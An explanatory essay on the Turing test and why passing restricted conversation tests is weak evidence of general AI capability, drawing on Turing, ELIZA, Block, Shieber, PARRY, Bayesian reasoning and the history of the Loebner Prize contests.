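# Why success in narrow conversation misleads judgments of general AI capability

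## The conversation test and the inference drawn from it

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, described it in 1950 as the "imitation game". He proposed it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too vague to answer. For decades no program came close to passing, but large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, now pass some versions.

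People who find that a machine talks like a person tend to conclude that it understands the subject, and then that it can do many other things. This wider ability is usually called general capability, meaning how well a system does across many different tasks, including ones that nobody showed it or prepared it for. How much a conversation reveals about general capability depends on what the judge could ask, how long the conversation lasted, what the judge expected to find, and how many worse conversations went unseen.

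### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a third person, whom Turing called the interrogator and later writers often call the judge. The judge knows them only as X and Y and puts questions to both. Their answers are typed so that the judge cannot hear their voices. At the end, the judge must say which one is the man. He tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does not help, since the man can type the same words.

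Turing then replaced the man with a machine. On the usual reading, the other witness is now simply a human, and the judge has to say which one is human.

The judge may raise any subject, and Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines to write the sonnet and, after half a minute, gets the sum wrong by a hundred. The judge cannot ask for practical demonstrations, so a witness may claim to be strong or beautiful without proving it. A long conversation in which the judge chooses the subjects therefore samples many tasks, which is the main reason to take the result seriously.

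Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student has understood something or only learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a candidate has written a sonnet with a summer's day in it. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the candidate has to explain why that doesn't count. Each question depends on the answer before it, so a candidate with a memorised speech would be stuck by the second or third. An examiner who had to stick to a list, or to stop after two questions, would learn much less.

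The 1950 game is now called a three-party test, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine and says which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, trace a simpler format to a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing imagined a jury questioning a single witness, either human or computer. This format led to the two-party test, in which the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which the judge says yes. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used the two-party test with five-minute conversations.

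Similar pass rates mean different things in the two formats. In a three-party test, a judge who cannot tell the witnesses apart will pick the machine as the human about half the time, so 50% is a natural baseline. A two-party test has no such baseline, because a suspicious judge can call every witness a machine and a trusting one can call every witness human. A machine's pass rate there means little unless it is compared with the pass rate of real people in the same experiment. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges identified real people as human 67% of the time.

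### The criterion and the forecast

Turing's paper contains a criterion for success and a forecast about computers, and later readers have often run them together.

Turing's criterion is whether the judge decides wrongly as often when the machine plays as when the man plays against the woman. It sets no percentage and no time limit. To apply it, an experimenter would also have to run the man-woman game and use the judges' error rate as the benchmark for the machine. Temtsin and colleagues, who could find no earlier experiment that had kept to Turing's instructions, did this at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They let each game run as long as the judge liked. In the man-woman game, the judges were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not statistically different from guessing. To match the men, a machine would therefore have to fool the judge in about 21 of 37 games.

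Turing gives his forecast later in the paper, before answering objections. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This is a guess about how far engineers would get by the year 2000. A machine could fulfil it even if judges identified the machine correctly more than two-thirds of the time. For example, 12 mistakes in 37 games would be enough.

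So the forecast sets a much lower bar than the criterion, at least if the New Zealand result is typical, and it also adds a five-minute limit. People have nevertheless long used the forecast as a pass mark. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, described the 70% figure as the requirement for passing "at a reasonably sophisticated level", and Temtsin and colleagues record that the organisers of a 2014 contest announced a pass based on it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that Turing set no strict threshold, though later interpreters often cite one of about two-thirds to 70%. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, state explicitly that the figure is part of the forecast.

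The 1952 broadcast also suggests that Turing never meant the 70% figure as the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues report that in the broadcast he put the passing of his test "at least 100 years" away, whereas he had expected the 70% figure to be reached in fifty. He could have become much more pessimistic in the two years between these predictions, but that seems less likely.

### ELIZA

The first well-known program to hold a conversation was a small one that Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained how it worked, hoping that readers would think less of it afterwards.

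ELIZA scans a user's sentence for keywords. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried at the time held about fifty. Each keyword can have a rank, and the highest-ranking one in the sentence determines how the program responds. During the scan, the program also swaps some words for others, so that "my" becomes "your". Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into pieces, and rules for putting some of those pieces back together after a stock phrase.

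Suppose a user types "I am worried about my sister". The program changes "my" to "your", matches the template "I am" followed by anything, and replaces "I am" with "How long have you been". The reply is "How long have you been worried about your sister?", which is what a kind listener might say. A user who types "I am a Capricorn" will get "How long have you been a Capricorn?", because the rule applies to whatever follows "I am", whether or not the result makes sense. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program gives a stock reply such as "Please go on", or sometimes returns to an earlier remark of the user's, which can look much like attentiveness.

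The best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who often turns the patient's words into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist is one of the few people who can hold a conversation while appearing to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the reply has some purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. The patient can supply all the knowledge and insight in such an exchange.

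Weizenbaum reported anecdotally that some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human, and he called this a striking form of Turing's test. But he thought the crucial test of understanding was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, and that being able to keep a conversation going was no substitute. ELIZA discarded nearly everything its users typed, so it had almost nothing to draw conclusions from.

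The tendency to imagine intelligence in a computer's behaviour on slight evidence is now known as the ELIZA effect. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, shows that Turing knew of it long before ELIZA. In a 1948 report, Turing remarked that playing chess against a machine feels like playing against something alive, and that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He also saw the opposite bias, in which people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour are little tempted to credit it with intelligence. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted average people rather than experts on machines as judges.

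Gonçalves argues that Turing would have barred ELIZA from the game, because a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Turing's 1951 lecture offers some support for this reading, since he described rigging a machine's education to produce a structure fixed in advance as a gross form of cheating. His 1950 paper is harder to reconcile with this reading. In response to the objection that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, Turing wrote that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the judge, which sounds like preparation for the test. Builders of later programs did prepare them to pass, and experimenters now commonly give a language model a persona prompt, meaning instructions to imitate a particular character and writing style, so most of the evidence comes from machines that people had prepared for the test.

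### From good talk to general capability

The inference that people draw from a good conversation has three steps:

1. The machine conversed well under these conditions.
2. So it understands what it was talking about.
3. So it can do what a person who talks like this can do.

This inference is reasonable for people. Someone who can talk sensibly about tax law for an hour can probably fill in a tax return, because people who have learnt to do the first have usually learnt to do the second as well. A machine may not have acquired its fluency in the same way. ELIZA could converse a little but had none of the other abilities we would expect from a person who could, though a different machine might have both.

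Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has complained for years about the inference from performance on one task to general competence. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that when people hear that a system has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence of a person who could perform it. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he used the example of chess programs of the time, which could beat any human player but could not tell a pupil why one kind of move was better than another. An online post, *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, quotes him applying the point to language. People hear fluent text, suppose that the model must reason like a person, and conclude that it must be able to do any white-collar job.

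Brooks is right that conversation is poor evidence of general ability, but his own conclusion was no better supported. His *Three Laws* essay asserted that language models cannot reason at all. That does not follow, because a machine may have an ability even if conversation is poor evidence for it, and the models' later performance on hard problems has undermined the claim.

The inference goes beyond the evidence for three reasons. First, limits on the topic, the time, the permitted questions or the character that the witness plays can exclude the very questions that the machine would fail. Second, judges fill the gaps in what a machine says with the knowledge and purpose they would assume in a person, as ELIZA's users did. Third, the public may see only the best of several attempts, versions or prompts.

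UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that language models given a persona prompt pass three-party tests of five and fifteen minutes. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, says there that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. By late 2026, conversation is no longer needed to show that AI systems are capable, because models have also reached gold-medal standard at olympiads and solved doctoral-level problems in several fields. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from evidence of this kind that current models already have general intelligence. In their scheme, as Johnson summarises it for the University of California, adequate conversation belongs to the lowest tier of evidence and expert work to the next. The connection between these tiers remains unsettled, because it is unclear whether someone who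 knew only that a machine had passed for human in a short chat would have had good grounds to expect olympiad results at gold-medal standard.

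## What a passed conversation test can prove

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, updated 2004) that a short conversation can justify expecting a machine to be generally capable, but only if the judge is free to ask anything.

### The quick-probe assumption

Dennett thought that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He called this the quick-probe assumption. A judge has time for only a few questions, but the machine's builders don't know which ones, so they have to prepare it for almost any question. A machine that can cope with almost any question has wide ability, so a short test can be enough to show it.

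He compared this with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a day picked at random, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch a professional sports match. A city that has all three will usually have most of the many other things that make a city great. The test works as long as nobody is trying to pass it. A small town could pass by hiring an orchestra and some athletes and borrowing a Rembrandt, but it would still lack those other things.

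Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, summarised Dennett's essay for an AI mailing list. Dennett concluded that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used", and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. He also thought the full test was so hard that no computer was likely ever to pass it. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for tests of five or fifteen minutes.

A restricted test lets a program's builders predict most of the conversations it will face. Suppose a judge has time for three questions, must keep to one topic, and is likely to choose from only about 20 questions at each turn. That makes about 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 likely conversations, and a small team could write replies for all of them. The program would do well on the test without being able to do anything else.

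Rules about how judges may ask questions also weaken a test. Judges at a 1991 contest in Boston had to keep to a set topic and avoid "trickery or guile". Shieber, who was a referee there, recalls the organisers and referees trying to work out what this allowed. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" was acceptable, because a stranger on a plane might ask it, but "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" was a trick question. Yet the breadbasket question is a much better test, because anyone who knows what a city is can answer it, and nobody would think to prepare a program for it.

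Shieber objected that Turing had chosen conversation because it is open-ended, so his inference fails once the organisers restrict the conversation. He did not object to narrow tests as such. A test of a well-defined task, such as withdrawing money from a bank account in response to a typed request, measures how well a machine does that task. But finance is only a subject area, so telling people to chat about it defines no task, and it also rules out most of the questions that made chatting informative.

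### Block's lookup table

The quick-probe assumption holds only if nobody can prepare for everything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block asked what would follow if somebody could.

Block imagined a test lasting an hour. A very large team lists every sequence of sentences that people could type in that time, and keeps those in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine that uses the list is very simple:

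1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C, and the machine looks for sequences that begin with A, B, C.
4. It types the fourth sentence of one of these, and continues in the same way until the hour is up.

The machine always has a sensible reply, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

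Block argued that his machine didn't have to be buildable, because he was attacking a definition. Some people held that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One conceivable thing that has the capacity without the intelligence is enough to refute that, whether or not it could exist. Block's own rough estimate shows why nobody could build the machine. There may be 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense (a figure he called arbitrary) and an hour has room for about 100 sentences, its list of conversations needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

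McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputed Block's argument even as a claim about what is conceivable. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its answers in advance and storing them. If cognitive scientists ever produce a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle turn that model into a table in the same way, without a team of writers. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. He also points out that Block's argument needs a fixed time limit and judges who cannot compare notes, since they might otherwise notice that one table is behind all the conversations.

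This dispute is about whether intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers. General capability depends on that much less. A table of prewritten replies that could respond sensibly to anything for an hour could also find the bug in a program or advise on a contract, as well as the people who wrote the replies could. Anyone predicting what the machine could do in that hour would have to treat it as capable. Block therefore shows that a pass does not logically guarantee thought, but his argument leaves the practical inference from conversation to other abilities largely unchanged.

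A remark Block makes in passing is a bigger threat to that inference. A machine in a Turing test only has to do as well as most people, and people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Block suggested that a hybrid of a fairly small stock of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's might do that well. Engineers could build such a machine, and its range would be far narrower than the full table's.

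McDermott is right that Block's table doesn't show that programmers always have enough tricks available, so a pass can still be some evidence. He complains that many readers have concluded otherwise. The table succeeds because it is complete, but a set of tricks has gaps, and whether a judge finds them depends on how freely and how long the judge can question the program.

### The test as an interactive proof

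Thirteen years after criticising the Boston contest, Shieber defended the unrestricted test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepted that Block's machine is conceivable, but asked how likely a machine without a general capacity for conversation would be to pass. He borrowed a method from computer science to answer.

In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions to test a claim she cannot check directly. Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks differ in structure and are not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one of them, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A prover who can tell the networks apart will always answer correctly if they differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. By repeating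 the test, the verifier can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes, although she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

Shieber treats the judge as the verifier. A machine counts here as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning, including those nobody ever tries. The judge draws *k* lines of questioning at random and passes the machine if it handles more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then at most e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

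Block's table of stored replies has the conversational capacity being tested, so passing the test does not rule it out. Shieber instead rules it out because of the size it would need to be. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of things the judge might have typed. After 670 characters there are some 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. Storing replies to only half of them would make the table about as large as one for conversations a single character shorter.

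He then estimated how much information the universe could hold. He assumed that the smallest region that could store one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and calculated that the observable universe could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A table as big as the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. If he had underestimated this capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would last for about 800 words, or four minutes. By the same reasoning, a table that filled a petabyte of storage, about 10¹⁶ bits, would run out after about 53 characters.

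If a machine keeps responding sensibly to freely chosen questions for more than a minute or so, it isn't looking up whole conversations. Shieber claimed only that Block's argument fails. He left open whether another argument might show that the test is insufficient for intelligence, and his conclusion covers only the capacity to converse, not other tasks.

The conclusion also depends on how the judge picks the questions. The calculation assumes random draws from everything a person could type. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts to earlier answers may do better than random, and a good one surely would. But a judge who asks every witness about the weather and their hobbies samples only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, even if the rules allow any question. The error bound then applies only to that fraction. The size argument also weakens, because predictable remarks carry much less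 than one bit per character, and a table can easily store replies to common greetings.

People who only read the transcript are in a worse position than the judge. A judge who knows what a program handles well can ask only about that, and the conversation will look just like a pass. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and thinks the only way to rule it out is to ask the questions oneself. A machine that secretly forwarded its questions to a person would also produce an impressive transcript. One of his reviewers objected that readers of any scientific paper are in the same position, since they did not run the experiment. Shieber agreed, and said that they rely on a publishing system in which false results tend to come to light when others fail to repeat them. Transcripts from product launches usually aren't checked this way.

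### Formal and functional competence

According to Shieber, even a judge who asks good questions learns only that the machine can converse. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) argues that people infer other abilities from this far too easily, and divides language skill into two kinds to explain why.

Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. A competent English speaker uses "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, such as reasoning about a problem, keeping track of a situation or persuading somebody. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language.

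A machine can have a lot of formal competence but little functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which completed the phrase "The meaning of life is" with text that included "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The sentence is grammatical, but its meaning is unclear. Mahowald and colleagues call inferring thought from fluency the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which critics conclude that a model that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

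Evidence from the human brain supports separating language from thought. In scanning studies, the areas that process language respond when people read or listen to sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or work out what a computer program does. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

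The stroke patients show that thought can survive without language. The fallacy concerns language without thought, and GPT-2 is more direct evidence of that. A language model also learns very differently from a child, so we cannot infer from the layout of the brain whether a machine can have one kind of competence without the other. Mahowald and colleagues themselves point out that people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so a model can pick up some of it from text.

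In early 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that leading models were close to human level in formal competence in English but still patchy in functional competence. The olympiad results have made that judgment outdated, at least for reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues did not claim that the distinction meant language models could never reason well, a view the results also refute. They doubted that learning to predict the next word would be enough by itself, and noted that developers were already adding other kinds of training and connecting models to outside tools.

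The distinction has held up better than the verdict. Formal competence appeared at about the time of GPT-2 and then levelled off, while other abilities kept growing. A person could plausibly have written both GPT-3's and GPT-4's answers about the meaning of life, and a reader who saw only those answers could not have told how much more capable GPT-4 was.

### How far a pass should move an estimate

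Passing a conversation test may be evidence of intelligence even if it isn't proof. Shieber credits this view to the philosopher James Moor, who proposed it in 1976. But Shieber doubts that anyone could say, without assuming the answer, whether "the machine is intelligent" explains a pass better than "the machine is looking up its replies." For general capability, we can at least say which numbers matter.

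The main one is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is if the machine is generally capable than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the effect of a pass:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Of 1,000 machines, 100 are generally capable and 900 are narrow, so a machine picked at random has a 10% chance of being capable. In a restricted test, capable machines pass with probability 0.9 and narrow ones with probability 0.6, so 90 capable machines and 540 narrow ones pass. Capable machines are only 1.5 times as likely to pass as narrow ones (the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.6). The probability that a machine that passed is capable is therefore 90 / 630, or about 14%, only four percentage points higher than before the test.

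If the judges can instead ask whatever they like, and narrow machines pass with probability 0.05, the same 90 capable machines pass but only 45 narrow ones do. The likelihood ratio is 18, and the probability that a machine that passes is generally capable is 90 / 135, or 67%.

The capable machines passed both tests equally often, so the whole difference comes from how often the narrow machines passed. The table varies that probability and keeps everything else the same.

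| Probability that a narrow machine passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of general capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 18 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 91% |

Even if capable machines always passed the restricted test, the figure in the top row would rise only from 14% to just under 16%. A report that a machine did brilliantly in conversation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a much weaker machine would have done under the same conditions.

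Failing the restricted test is more informative than passing it. Ten capable machines and 360 narrow ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability of general capability from 10% to just under 3%. This assumes the builders wanted the machine to pass. A very capable model without a persona prompt may fail by identifying itself as an AI.

The length of a conversation test strongly affects how often narrow machines pass. Suppose a narrow machine has an 80% chance of passing each question, and a capable one has a 99% chance. Then 51% of narrow machines would pass a test of three questions, but only about 5% would pass a test of thirteen, compared with 88% of capable ones. A longer test is only this effective if the later questions are as hard to predict as the first. If they stay within a topic that the builders prepared for, a narrow machine's chance on each question might be 98%, and 77% of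 narrow machines would pass all thirteen.

An invented character can also help a narrow machine by excusing its failures. The program that won the 1991 contest had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so judges could mistake its nonsense for whimsy. Knowing the rules in advance helps builders choose such a character. The result also depends on how judges question the machine. Block noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. If the public sees only the best of several attempts, the relevant probability is that a narrow machine would pass at least once, which is higher than its probability of passing on a single attempt.

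The 0.05 for an open test also depends on what the narrow machines are like. It might be too high for a program like ELIZA. It could easily be too low for a language model that writes well about anything but reasons badly, because chatting about films and weekend plans takes little reasoning. If the judge never asks for more, the narrow model may pass as often as it would in a restricted test, and the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1.5. To raise the ratio to 18, the judge has to set tasks that require functional competence, such as working through a problem the model is unlikely to have seen before.

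Repeating a restricted test does not solve the problem either, because the passes are not independent. If they were, ten passes would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and would raise the estimate from 10% to 87%. But a narrow program that passes because the questions stay within its range will pass the next time for the same reason, and another hundred similar conversations would mostly confirm that it can handle that range.

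## Contests with restricted topics, short sessions and invented characters

From the 1970s to the 2010s, people repeatedly had judges assess simple programs under restrictive rules, which gives us evidence of how often narrow programs pass restricted tests. In several cases, we know both how the judges voted and how the programs produced their replies.

### PARRY

PARRY is a program that imitates a patient with paranoia. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, and his colleagues built it as a model of paranoid thinking. It checks whatever an interviewer types for insults, threats and signs of goodwill, and raises or lowers three numbers that stand for fear, anger and mistrust. These numbers help determine which list of prepared replies the program uses. If it recognises nothing in the remark, it asks what the interviewer means, continues with its topic or starts a new one, any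 of which a suspicious patient might do.

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) tested whether experts could tell the program PARRY from a paranoid patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a patient by teletype, without knowing that one of them was a program. Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They then asked 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, although 41 replies is a small sample, and the true share of psychiatrists who would answer correctly could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 67%.

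The experiment left almost no way to detect the program. The judges could only read the interviews. The interviewers could ask questions, but they asked only what a psychiatrist asks a patient, because they had no reason to ask anything else. The researchers did this deliberately. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) explained in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* that interviewers who know about a program start asking questions designed to expose it, which didn't help the researchers measure paranoia. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts could conduct the interviews.

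A later experiment showed that the coin-toss result meant little. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, made a version called RANDOM-PARRY that picked PARRY's lines at random. This was a control bot, a weak program included to check that judges can detect a machine at all. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients, 34 were right and 35 were wrong. In this test, a program that responded to the interviewer did no better than one that ignored the interviewer.

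The psychiatrists had noticed the random version's nonsense but apparently attributed it to illness. Colby and Hilf also asked them to rate symptoms from 0 to 9, and *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1975) gives the average ratings for thought disorder as 2.99 for the patients, 3.78 for PARRY and 5.94 for the random version. Similarly, while the team was developing PARRY, three clinicians had read its irrelevant replies as a sign of brain damage.

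Critics told Colby that PARRY was a conjuring trick, because people who saw it answer a few questions well assumed it could answer all the others. Colby partly agreed. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew so little. He also thought that asking judges to pick out the machine was a weak test, since over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human".

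Weizenbaum replied with a parody. He announced a program that simulated what psychiatrists then called infantile autism by giving no response at all, which he said was how such a patient would behave. He said the program would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### The 1991 Loebner contest

Colby also entered a program in the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had offered $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted Turing test. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass it, so they ran a restricted test with a $1,500 prize for the most humanlike entry.

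According to Shieber, ten judges were to question six programs and four people for about fifteen minutes each. Faulty equipment reduced the number of people from four to two, and press deadlines cut the conversations to about seven minutes. Each terminal had one topic, and the ban on "trickery or guile" applied throughout. The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfactions in relationships and second-grade school subjects. The two people chose Shakespeare and women's clothing.

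The judges had answered a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing, and the organisers chose people without expertise in computing. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, reports that applicants chatted with ELIZA at their interviews on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half said they had been talking to a human. One successful applicant, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that during the contest she treated each witness as "human until proven computer" and tried to have interesting conversations.

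The judges each ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the ones they thought were machines and the ones they thought were people. On average, both people ranked above all six programs. But five of the ten judges put the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's "whimsical conversation", on the human side of the line. Two judges did the same for Colby's program on relationships, and one did for a program that imitated a seven-year-old. Shieber counts three judges who mistook Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine, while Seibel counts two.

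The best program, Weintraub's, fooled half the panel, as newspapers reported, but the judges called the six programs human in only eight of 60 verdicts (13%). For the other five programs, it was three of 50. Counting the verdicts on the two people as well, the judges were right about 86% of the time.

Shieber suspected that the scoring had produced some of the errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were people, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who mistook a person for a machine therefore had to call a machine a person to reach two. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that two judges had ignored the instruction and counted only one witness as human. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one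 or both of the real people. Shieber answered that two forced mistakes were exactly what he had been suggesting. Epstein's argument is stronger, because even if both forced mistakes concerned Weintraub's program, three of the ten judges still took it for a person without being forced to.

### Why whimsy worked

One judge told Weintraub's program that it had been a long day with unpleasant weather, and asked for "any jokes that could lift the clouds". The program replied: "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." It then asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". A word like "weather" had apparently triggered the first sentence. The second repeated one of the judge's own sentences with the pronouns swapped, a technique ELIZA had used. This reply could pass for a dry joke on a terminal labelled "whimsical conversation", though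 it would have been a poor answer on one labelled "burgundy wines".

Shieber called the topic unfalsifiable because even nonsense fitted it, and he named the strategy "PARRY's finesse". Two decades earlier, Colby's team had seen the same effect in informal experiments, where a human who joked around could not be distinguished from a program with a poor grasp of language. Epstein told Discover (1992) that people are "very tolerant" of wise men, poets and the mentally ill, and accept them as human even when they talk nonsense.

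The rules also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have exposed it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules banned trickery. He then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also banned. Discover's reporter, who was not bound by the rules, asked the program how it felt to be the most human computer on the planet. It repeated the question word for word and then asked, "Why are you concerned over my big win?"

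At least one judge decided that Clay was a machine because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. This matters when inferring general capability from the result, because a witness could lose votes for knowing a lot and keep them while talking nonsense.

Judges continued to mistake people for programs. The 1993 contest had three programs and five people, and referees still walked round the room to keep judges to the set subjects. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) records that judges took two of the five people for software, and that one judge ranked Weintraub's program above both. In 2003, each of the two hidden humans got at least one score meaning "definitely a machine".

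The human witnesses also adapted. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) describes a journalist who took part in 1994 and was rated the most human witness. The journalist attributed this to being irritable and openly rude to the judges instead of simply answering their questions.

### Opening the topics

From 1995, the judges could talk about anything and ask trick questions. According to Hutchens, the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. But all the judges now came from the computer industry, and most were journalists, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the open topics.

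Thomas Whalen's program better illustrates the effect of the change. It had won in 1994 with a restricted topic. To keep the conversation narrow in 1995, Whalen invented a barely literate cleaner who didn't read newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner also had a story to tell about a boss who suspected him of stealing a radio. The program gave sensible answers when a judge asked where the cleaner worked or why his boss was angry, but it could only say "Huh?" and "Beats me" when the same judge objected to being called an asshole.

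Whalen concluded that judges preferred to introduce their own subjects. They agreed that his program had the clearest personality of all the entries, but they did not consider it more intelligent for that reason. They were also less tolerant of "I don't know" than of an irrelevant reply. Weintraub's program, which relied on irrelevant replies, won again.

Hutchens decided to show how little it took to win. He gave himself one month, February 1996, and began by reading the transcripts of earlier contests. Word-for-word repetition had exposed programs most often, so he made sure that his program, HeX, never did it. Longer replies seemed more human, so he wrote long ones. He prepared jokes in response to judges' favourite tricks, such as sums and made-up words. He modelled HeX's character, a chatty Australian, on himself. HeX won the 1996 contest, which did not restrict topics.

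The organisers changed the rules several more times. From 2004, judges compared a program with a human, which made the contest a three-party test. Session length also rose and fell over the years. The table shows four of the contests.

| Year | Topics | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One per terminal | About 7 minutes per witness | 5 of 10 judges took the best program for human; about 86% of all verdicts correct |
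| 2000 | Open | About 15 minutes per witness | 91% of verdicts correct after 5 minutes, 93% after 15 |
| 2008 | Open | 5 minutes for a program and a human together | 3 of 12 judges took the best program for human |
| 2010 | Open | 25 minutes for a program and a human together | 1 judge fooled |

*College hosts computer IQ contest* (The Dartmouth, 2000) reports the figures for 2000, the target year of Turing's 70% forecast. The programs fell far short of the forecast, and at least one judge mistook three of the four human witnesses for a computer.

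The best program clearly did worse after the topics were opened. For the programs as a group, the change looks much smaller, from 86% of verdicts correct to 91%, because most of them had fooled hardly anyone even on a topic of their own choosing. In the 2000 contest, which provides the table's only comparison where just the session length changed, ten more minutes raised the share of correct verdicts by two percentage points. Judges who are already right nine times out of ten have little room to improve, so this small gain doesn't show that longer sessions are useless.

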